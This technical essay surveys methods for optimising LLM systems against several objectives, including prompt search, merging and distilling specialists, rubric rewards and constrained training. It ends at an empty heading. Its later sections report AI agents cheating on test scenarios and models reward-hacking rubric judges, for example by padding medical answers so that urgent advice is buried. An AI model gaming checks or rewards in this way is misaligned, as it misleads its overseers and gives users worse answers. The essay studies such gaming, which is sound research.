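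In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers measure the resources a search uses. They replayed 600 searches, 40 for each of three evolutionary methods on each of five tasks, and compared them with independent sampling. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

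Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token counts, after removing programs that exploited errors in the scoring. Evolution's lead over sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The evolutionary methods choose parents in different ways but did about equally well on this problem. These margins probably understate what evolution can do, because the comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, whose results were still improving when sampling had levelled off.

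Most of the problems in these studies have a single score, such as the sum of the radii, and no components to select on, so the studies don't refute selection by task. A prompt for HotpotQA, by contrast, has a result on each of hundreds of questions, and two prompts with the same average can succeed on different questions. But simple methods often match much more complex systems, which makes it harder to assume that GEPA's selection rule explains its results.

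### Leading on a task by luck

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In the comparison on Qwen3 8B, the model's answers involved some randomness, and GEPA scores each new prompt only once on each task in the selection set. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this noise, but the noise remains when prompts are compared on a single task.

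Suppose two prompts get graded scores, and one's true score is 5 points higher on every task. If random noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 20 points, the better prompt scores higher on only 57% of tasks, so selecting by task picks it 57% of the time. Selecting by the average over PUPA's 111 selection tasks would pick it 97% of the time.

With right-or-wrong scores, noise can also keep the check for dominance from removing bad prompts. Suppose one prompt solves each of 300 tasks with a probability of 80%, and another solves each with a probability of 40%. The second prompt is worse on every task, but the first dominates it only by solving every task that the second solves, which practically never happens. On average, the better prompt solves 240 tasks, the worse one solves 120, and both fail on 36. The tasks that both fail count toward each prompt's weight, so the weights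 are 276 and 156, and GEPA picks the worse prompt 36% of the time.

Some of these choices may still be useful by adding variety to the search. But variety that comes from noise is unrelated to what a prompt is good at, and a random choice from the pool would provide it too. This is another reason to include random choice when comparing selection rules.

Luck also affects the choice of the final prompt by average. When a search scores *k* candidates on *n* tasks and none is truly better than the starting prompt, Giummarra and colleagues estimate the apparent gain of the best one as roughly

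σ ÷ √*n* × √(2 ln *k*)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate and the starting prompt. In their HotpotQA search with DeepSeek, nine candidates, 100 tasks and a σ of 18.1 points give an apparent gain of 3.8 points from luck alone. The search reported a gain of 1.3, which became a loss of 0.8 on held-out tasks. In the mathematics search, luck would account for about 3.4 points. The reported gain was 6.0, and the improvement carried over to new problems.

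Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when they evolved agents that answer competition mathematics questions. Every automatic search chose an agent whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the selection questions and the test. The accuracy of a simple majority vote over several answers, which nobody had selected for a high score, fell by only about 5 points. Their remedy is to re-evaluate the most promising fifth of the candidates more thoroughly before choosing. A search that selects by task could similarly rerun a prompt on the tasks where it alone has the highest score.

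### A fair comparison of selection rules

To find out whether selecting by task helps, a researcher would keep GEPA's loop and vary only the choice of the parent. At least five rules are worth comparing:

- the prompt with the best average;
- a random prompt from the pool;
- a random prompt, with better averages more likely;
- GEPA's rule;
- lexicase selection.

If GEPA's rule beats only the first, its advantage probably comes from variety. If it also beats the two random rules, the results on individual tasks matter. If lexicase selection does better still, selection should protect specialists more than GEPA does.

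Every version needs the same model to write the revisions, the same starting prompt and the same written feedback, because even small differences in the instructions can matter. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing three times with expert hints in the prompt and three times without. It reached the best known result in all three runs with hints and in only one of the three without.

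All versions should have equal budgets in tokens as well as in rollouts, because evolved prompts can be much longer than the originals. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt raised the average input from about 160 tokens to about 1,400, and the total tokens per response by 63%. All versions should choose the final prompt in the same way, and the researcher should then test it on tasks not used in the search.

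Each rule also needs several complete searches, because testing one final prompt many times doesn't measure how much results vary between searches. If final scores vary between searches with a standard deviation of 5 points, a researcher needs about 11 searches per rule for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. The comparison in *Harmony Harness* averaged only three runs. More runs should be affordable, at least with small models. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's searches across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, so running five rules 11 times each would cost about $4,700.

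## Combining parts that were improved separately

Keeping specialists helps a search only if it can later combine their strengths. Whether that works depends on how strongly the system's parts affect each other.

### When improvements don't add up

Suppose a question-answering system has a searcher that fetches documents and a writer that reads them and answers. One team makes the searcher fetch 20 documents instead of 5, so it misses the right one less often. Another team makes the writer summarise every document before it answers. Each change helps when tested alone, but with both in place the writer has 20 documents to summarise and often reaches its output limit before it answers.

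| Share of questions answered correctly | Old writer | New writer |
|---|---|---|
| Old searcher | 50% | 58% |
| New searcher | 60% | 35% |

The *interaction* between two changes is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = both changes − first only − second only + neither

The interaction here is 35 − 60 − 58 + 50 = −33 points. Without it, the gains of 10 and 8 points would have raised the score from 50% to 68%. Making both changes is better than making only the better one if the interaction removes less than the smaller gain, which here means it must be above −8 points.

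Interaction can also be positive. In the earlier example of the two file formats, it is 3 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 5, because switching only one job to the new format breaks the program. A search that improves one part at a time therefore never finds the better pair. (H-IFF has the same difficulty, since 0000 and 1111 are both perfect halves but make a poor whole.)

With two versions of two modules, a developer can simply test all four systems. With ten modules there are 1,024.

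### GEPA's merge step

GEPA can optimise systems with several modules, each with its own prompt, and it rewrites one prompt at a time. Two lines of descent from the same ancestor may therefore improve different modules. The optional merge step looks for two such candidates and builds a new one from them. Agrawal and colleagues require that neither candidate descends from the other, and that both are on the Pareto front and score higher on average than their common ancestor.

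The new candidate takes each module from the line that changed it. If both lines changed a module, the new candidate takes the version from the candidate with the higher average score. GEPA then tests the result on a few tasks, as it does with rewritten prompts.

The conditions for merging don't detect interactions between parts. The new searcher and the new writer above would both qualify because each beats the original system, and only the test after merging could reveal the problem.

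Merging raised the average over six benchmarks from 65.22 to 66.36 with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it from 54.85 to 52.40 with Qwen3 8B. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks didn't change. The system for one of them, AIME, has only one module, so there is nothing to merge. Scores on the other four benchmarks varied a lot.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini | with merging | Qwen3 8B | with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
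| HotpotQA | 69.00 | 65.67 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 52.72 | 55.95 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 51.67 | 56.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 94.47 | 96.46 | 91.85 | 86.26 |

Badly matched modules probably don't explain the losses, because a merged candidate must pass the same tests as any other before GEPA returns it. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the losses to when merges happened and how the budget was split between merging and rewriting, which they kept the same for both models. They suggest merging only once the lines differ enough.

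Chance may also have affected the results. On IFBench, the Qwen search with merging ended with a score below the starting prompt's 36.90. The test set uses kinds of instructions that don't occur in the selection set, so the chosen prompt may have transferred badly. Counting how often a merged candidate beats both its parents would test merging more directly than comparing final scores.

### A reward for each part

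Another approach is to improve each part separately but reward it for what it contributes to the whole. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems whose parts may be prompts, trainable models, numerical settings or a choice between models. Each part gets a *local reward*, which scores that part's output. The local reward has to agree with the performance of the whole system, so if it scores one output at least as high as another, the system must also do at least as well on average when it continues from the first.

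To train a local reward for a part, Optimas runs the system up to that part and samples two outputs from it. It then finishes the run several times from each output. A language model is trained to give a higher score to the output with the better average result. Optimas then improves the part in small steps, using reinforcement learning if the part is a model or trying candidate prompts if it is a prompt. As the parts change, Optimas updates the local rewards with new runs.

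Optimas uses these updates to handle interactions between components. Summarising every document should earn a high local reward when the searcher fetches 5 documents and a low one when it fetches 20. If the local rewards are accurate, the example system ends at 60% when Optimas changes the searcher first and at 58% when it changes the writer first. In both cases, it avoids the combination that scores 35%.

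Positive interaction remains a problem because Optimas changes one part at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to a system that no change to a single part can improve. The program that uses the old file format for both jobs is such a system, although a better program exists.

They tested Optimas on five systems, with about as many complete runs as the two main prompt-optimisation methods they compared it with.

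| Task | Original system | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but the baseline they used wasn't always the strongest. In programming, for example, they compared Optimas with a method that had made the system worse. The average gain is 11.0% when Optimas is compared with the best alternative for each system, including the original system.

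One of the other methods trains each part to imitate its own outputs from runs that ended well. It made three of the five systems worse and lowered the HotpotQA score from 33.8 to 21.2. Interaction between the parts could explain this, but imitation may also be a poor way to train them.

The local rewards should give the higher score to whichever of two outputs is better for the whole system, but they did so only 78% of the time. GPT-4o, shown 20 examples, did no better than chance at the same task. In tests on two of the systems, less accurate local rewards led to smaller gains.

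### Averaging the weights of specialists

Developers can combine several language models by averaging their weights, even though a single model has no modules to swap. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues trained copies of the same initial model, each on a different reward, and then averaged the copies parameter by parameter. A developer who wants shorter answers can give the copy trained for brevity a larger share of the average, without further training.

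The copies need a shared starting point because weights interact. A tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, doubles its input whether the weights are (2, 1) or (−2, −1). The average of the two is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. Large networks trained from different random starts can differ like this in many places. Copies of one model start with matching weights, and small changes usually leave them compatible. If training moves one copy from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1) and another to (2, 1.1), both multiply their input by 2.2, and their average multiplies it by 2.205.

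If the weight changes are small enough that log-probabilities change in proportion to them, averaging two models' weights also averages their log-probabilities. The model in the earlier example writes program A, which works but is insecure, program B, which is secure but useless, or program C, the compromise. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training only on whether the program works makes the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to *e*¹⁰, 1 and *e*⁴. Training only on security makes them proportional to 1, *e*¹⁰ and *e*⁴. Averaging the log-probabilities makes them proportional to *e*⁵, *e*⁵ and *e*⁴, so the combined model writes A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%.

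Training on the equally weighted sum gave exactly these figures. So in this ideal case, averaging models trained on separate rewards gives the same result as training on a weighted sum, and it favours C no more than the sum does. The benefit of averaging is that the developer can choose the weights after training.

Averaging also dilutes what each specialist has learned, because the average of three specialists contains a third of each one's changes. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and the result kept 33% of their gains over the initial model. *Task arithmetic*, which adds up the specialists' changes and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor, kept 86%.

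Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, scaled the changes from five specialists by 0.6 before combining them. The changes for instruction following had almost nothing in common with the others, and the merged models kept 57% and 66% of the gain on IFBench, close to the 60% expected from the scaling alone. The changes for mathematics, science and code partly pointed in the same direction, and the merged models did better at mathematics than the mathematics specialists.

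Merging can also harm only one of the two skills being combined. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), adding a coding specialist to a mathematics specialist raised the score on the 2024 AIME problems from 77.7 to 80.3, but adding the mathematics specialist to the coding specialist lowered the score on a coding benchmark from 65.0 to 60.4.

Sharing a starting model doesn't help much if the specialists then move far from it. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists trained with both reinforcement learning and large-scale fine-tuning. Averaging kept 24.1% of their gains, and the best of the three merging methods kept 42.3%.

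### Learning from several teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate others, the teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes a response to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as its teacher. In a common version, the advantage of each token is

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Every token therefore gets its own signal, unlike in GRPO.

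Several laboratories have switched to this method. *To Mix or To Merge* lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as 2025 models trained on different domains together in reinforcement learning, and GLM-4.5 as one built from separate specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the previous model's joint training stage with distillation from more than ten specialists, to avoid the performance losses often seen with joint training and weight merging. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve.

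In these pipelines, each prompt usually has one teacher, so the student learns separate skills without having to match two specialists on the same response. This is easier than the running case, where the same answer has to be right, well formatted and short. A developer could give one prompt several teachers with fixed weights, but the ideal student would then average their log-probabilities, which again combines the components in a weighted sum.

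The student can still do worse than its best teacher on some tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, compares the two on twelve benchmarks. The student did better on eight, by up to 4.1 points, but it fell 6.3 points short on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 3.9 points short on creative writing. The teacher for creative writing was an earlier version of the student, so distillation made the model worse at it. These shortfalls conflict with the report's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains.

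A shared starting point matters here too. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at mathematics but started from a different model. The student's score on the 2026 AIME problems dropped from 65.3% to 51.6%. With a version of the method that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, it dropped from 64.8% to 0.4%. The new teacher often gave very low probabilities to what the student wrote, so the student learned mainly what to avoid.

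Liang, Qu and colleagues had a similar problem with specialists that had diverged, and basic distillation kept only 30.0% of their gains. Their method first averages the weights of the student and all the specialists, which brings the student's predictions closer to every specialist's. It then trains the student mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't, giving every specialist equal weight. This kept 91.3% of the gains, and a short extra round of training on the skills that still lagged raised the figure to 97.0%.

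### Separate specialists or joint training

The alternative is to train one model on every domain at once, scoring each prompt with its own domain's reward. The table shows how much of the specialists' average gain over the initial model each method kept. Figures above 100% mean the single model beat the specialists in their own domains on average.

| Comparison | Joint training | Weight merging | Distillation |
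|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion parameters | 108% | 107% | 111% |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues, 4 billion | 77% | 97% | 91% |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues, 8 billion | 107% | 99% | 95% |
| Ma and colleagues, 30 billion | 88% | 86% | 94% |
| Liang, Qu and colleagues, 35 billion | not tested | 42% | 97% |

No method is best in every comparison. Distillation looks best in the last two rows, which come from teams proposing a form of it. Most of Ma and colleagues' lead over joint training comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of tasks and the jointly trained one 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500, each attempted once. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between two specialists, their merged versions and a jointly trained model on a benchmark for agents, though the test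 could have detected only a large difference.

The averages also hide opposite results in different domains. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Wu, Yang and colleagues got 47.2% on the 2026 AIME problems from joint training, 39.9% from the mathematics specialist and 41.0% from distillation. Science and code problems apparently helped the joint model with mathematics, while the distilled model stayed close to its teacher. On IFBench, where the other domains don't help, the joint 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.8, the distilled one 47.3 and the specialist 49.0. Only 19% of the joint model's prompts were about following instructions, so a larger share might have closed some of this gap.

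Joint training takes less compute if the specialists don't exist yet. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it took 10,051 GPU-hours, while training and distilling five specialists took 17,230. With a similar amount of computation, 200 training steps for each specialist and 1,000 for the joint model, the joint model scored 4.15 points higher on average. Wu, Yang and colleagues' smaller model took 3,042 GPU-hours with joint training and 5,960 with specialists and distillation. But separate training lets teams work in parallel, and if one run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

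A developer can also combine joint training with separate training of specialists. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes an image model that was well balanced after joint training but fell short of its potential on some kinds of editing. Its developers then distilled specialist models into it.

None of this shows that combining specialists produces abilities that the initial model lacked. Wu, Yang and colleagues let their smaller models attempt each AIME problem up to 32 times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The merged, jointly trained and distilled models all clearly beat the initial model with one attempt, but none did measurably better with 32.

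## Components that are gamed, missing or too many

Every method so far treats the component scores as accurate. But a model can pass a check without having the quality the check is meant to measure, and a developer can leave an important quality unmeasured.

### Passing a check without doing the task

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that models often learn to cheat in training, and that even low rates matter because agents get many opportunities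 to cheat every day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan also gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The next lowest rate there was 39%. The Center's researchers describe a case in which an agent may use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The fake would get full marks on a component that checks only whether the picture looks right, whether or not the developer adds that component's score to others.

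In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured gaming separately for each criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and another language model judged which criteria an answer met. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models marked the answers again. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject.

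| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of what the medical model learned late in training was therefore how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

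Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer provided only some of them. In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that wasn't there, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. Splitting a criterion such as "recommends a heart scan and explains why" into two would help with only the first kind of mistake, because the judge could no longer give full credit for half the content.

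### What no component measures

Suppose one model scores 80 for correctness and 90 for format, and a second scores 82 and 91 but invents twice as many references. If nobody measures invented references, the second model scores higher on every measured component, so it dominates the first and has a higher total under any positive weights. A search on the total and a search on the components would both discard the model that invents fewer references.

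Similarly, in the medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

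Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or avoiding something. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but fell slightly on the second kind, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they didn't train on a rubric with a different balance.

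Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead, so adding components doesn't necessarily improve coverage of what matters.

### Criteria or one overall judgement

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rubric gives a better reward than a single overall rating. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge always gave one overall rating, but the information it received varied.

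| What the judge had besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| a rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric clearly helped. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat using a reference answer, but the lead is only 0.3 points. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

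They also compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weighted marks. In *implicit aggregation*, as in the table, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating. Implicit aggregation did best overall, so the benefit came from writing down the criteria and didn't require separate scores.

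A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), makes the stronger claim that splitting quality into criteria resists gaming by itself. Later experiments suggest it doesn't when a program adds up the criteria scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured its *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Language models graded both.

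| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| same sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| same sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| one rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

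The researchers found the reason by editing the untrained model's answers and checking how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Replacing the key decision with a few medical terms could therefore increase an answer's reward.

Grouping the criteria changes this incentive because an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, independently. If the points are summed, a small improvement on any criterion has the same value, which we can set to 1. If the group gives all 3 points or none, improving an easy criterion is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27, and improving the hard one is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43. But if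 the model meets each criterion only 10% of the time, improving any of them is worth 0.03, so a group of hard criteria provides almost no guidance.

The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also rewrites each group as a short description that names conditions for failure, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness, about the same as one overall rating. Both are still far below the untrained model. (Imitating example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions weren't to blame.)

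The damage also depends on the subject. Summing the criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. On a benchmark of research questions, where broad answers are the goal, summing did better than grouping.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives independent evidence from a medical model. After 200 training steps, explicit aggregation (summing the criteria) scored 56.2 on the hard HealthBench questions, and implicit aggregation (giving one overall rating) scored 50.5. With a penalty for length, explicit aggregation scored 3.8 and implicit aggregation 31.9, because explicit aggregation had made the answers about twice as long. The developers chose implicit aggregation. They argue that an overall rating stops rising once further details no longer change the judge's opinion, while a sum rises with every additional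 criterion met.

### Better ways to add criteria

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that express confidence as a number instead of answering yes or no. If meeting one criterion typically raises the judge's score by 30 and meeting another raises it by 10, the first counts three times as much in a plain sum.

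Rescaling the scores so that each criterion has the same effect can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups of answers that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that the judge barely distinguishes good from bad answers on some criteria, so rescaling those criteria mostly amplifies noise. GDPO has a similar problem when it scales up small differences on a reward that the model has nearly mastered. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers gave Fan and colleagues better rankings than the other methods they tried.

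*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the marks as evidence about one underlying quality, much as some exams give more weight to questions that distinguish strong students from weak ones. Its method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four sets of questions. The method assumes that all the criteria point to the same quality, so it doesn't suit components that conflict.

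*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the evaluation of existing answers, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. This is compatible with the medical results because different formulas may rank ordinary answers similarly, while training searches for unusual answers that one formula overrates.

Developers can also add checks for known tricks. If avoiding a trick earned points, it would become another easy way to raise the score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore uses such checks only as vetoes. If a check detects a trick, it cancels any positive reward the image got for its general appeal; otherwise it changes nothing. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole rubric reward to zero when an answer fails any such check. Vetoes work only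 against tricks that someone has noticed and the check can detect.

### Thresholds instead of weights

A weighted sum keeps paying for more of a component, however much the model already has. A constraint asks only for enough. In the running example, a developer might ask for the shortest responses that are right at least 80% of the time and well formatted at least 95% of the time. Training then maximises

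brevity + *λ*₁ × (share correct − 0.80) + *λ*₂ × (share well formatted − 0.95)

where each *λ* is a *multiplier*, a weight that changes during training. After each batch, the multiplier becomes

new *λ* = old *λ* + step size × (threshold − achieved share)

but never drops below zero. With a step size of 2, the format multiplier rises by 0.1 when 90% of responses are well formatted and falls by 0.04 when 97% are. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives where such multipliers can settle for agents with several budgets. If a multiplier settles above zero, the agent meets that limit exactly. If it settles at zero, the limit no longer affects training.

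Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used this idea to prevent gaming in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model with scores from other models trained to predict people's preferences. They combined several of these reward models, each useful only up to a certain score. Raising a score past that point made the text worse, so their method uses multipliers to keep each reward within its useful range.

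The developer has to find those points first. In a later reimplementation, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a model to maximise the reward and looked for the score at which a more trusted measure stopped improving. This requires a trusted measure, which developers often lack. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the points move when the reward models are correlated, so testing each reward alone can give the wrong points. They proposed a way to search for the right ones within a single training run.

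In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested constraints on nearly the same problem as the running example. They rewarded short answers to grade-school mathematics problems and set thresholds for correctness, format and giving a whole number. One version added the rewards before scaling them, as GRPO does, and the other scaled each reward separately, as GDPO does. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

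| Model size | GDPO | Constraints, total scaled | Constraints, rewards scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

The evidence is clearest for the smallest model, because constraints with separate scaling raised its accuracy by 8.3 points at the same answer length. The largest model's answers were also twice as long, so GDPO with a higher weight on correctness might have done as well.

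Constraints didn't reliably help when the method scaled only the total reward, probably because of the same effect that let a tiny prediction reward dominate in Wang's text-game experiments. When every rollout in a group meets the same constraints, dividing by the spread cancels the small weight on length. Such groups must be common, since a 7-billion-parameter model solves most of these problems. Scaling each component separately preserves the weight on length.

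Girgis and colleagues also trained a model to plan routes for a simulated car, with thresholds of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. On ordinary test scenes, its overall score rose from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.774. Training directly on the benchmark score, which drops to zero after any serious violation, lowered the overall score to 0.612, and training on a weighted sum with tuned weights lowered it to 0.623. Setting thresholds did not guarantee that the model would meet them. The model trained with thresholds missed all three on the test scenes, staying on the road in only 92.8% of them.

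*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the related objection that the usual proofs cover an average over the policies that training passes through, but averaging the parameters of a large model doesn't produce that average policy. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected violation is above the threshold.

A threshold on a component's average can also be met by mixing programs that each fail on one component. Program A scored 10 for working and 0 for security, B scored 0 and 10, and C scored 4 on both. Suppose the developer wants programs that work as well as possible with an average security of at least 4. The best policy writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average of (6, 4), and never writes C, the usable program. If the developer instead requires that 99% of programs score at least 4 for security, a program's reward is its score for working,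 plus *λ* if it scores at least 4 for security. The rewards are then 10 for A, *λ* for B and 4 + *λ* for C, so C has the highest reward once *λ* exceeds 6.

Thresholds still need tuning. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), allowing more harm made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers chose the threshold that gave a good balance. A threshold such as "right at least 80% of the time" is easier to understand and check than "a weight of 0.6". But a model can game a component to meet a threshold, just as it can to raise a weighted sum.

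### The cost of many components

Comparing candidates by dominance quickly becomes useless as components are added. Suppose *m* components are independent and two random candidates never tie on any of them. Each candidate has a 1/2ᵐ probability of beating the other on all *m*, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/2ᵐ. The last column of the table gives the average size of the Pareto front among 100 random candidates.

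| Components | Chance that one of two candidates dominates | Candidates on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

With ten components, a search that keeps all non-dominated candidates discards almost none of them. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per question.

Ties make the problem less severe. If each of ten components is a yes-or-no check that a candidate passes half the time, one of two candidates dominates the other about 11% of the time. In a real search, many new candidates are also worse than their parents on nearly every component.

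Positive correlation helps much more. If the scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of components has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of dominance is 2/(*m* + 1). For ten components, that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if they are independent. Negative correlation lowers the chance. Two components with a correlation of −0.9 rank only 14% of pairs, compared with 50% for independent ones, because a candidate that is good at one is usually bad at the other.

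In a sum, correlated components give extra weight to the quality they share. If four of five equally weighted criteria measure thoroughness in slightly different ways and the fifth measures correctness, thoroughness gets 80% of the weight. Exact copies of a component don't change which candidates dominate others, but they do affect lexicase selection, as the experiment with copied tests showed.

More components also give a model more to exploit. If each of 26 criteria independently has a 5% chance of containing a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 74%. In an equally weighted sum, exploiting one criterion gains at most 1/26 of the total. Lexicase selection and dominance protect a candidate that leads on a single criterion, even if it leads by exploiting a loophole. But under the sum, a candidate that misses the most important criterion also loses only 1/26 of the total.

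### Finding the component that blocks learning

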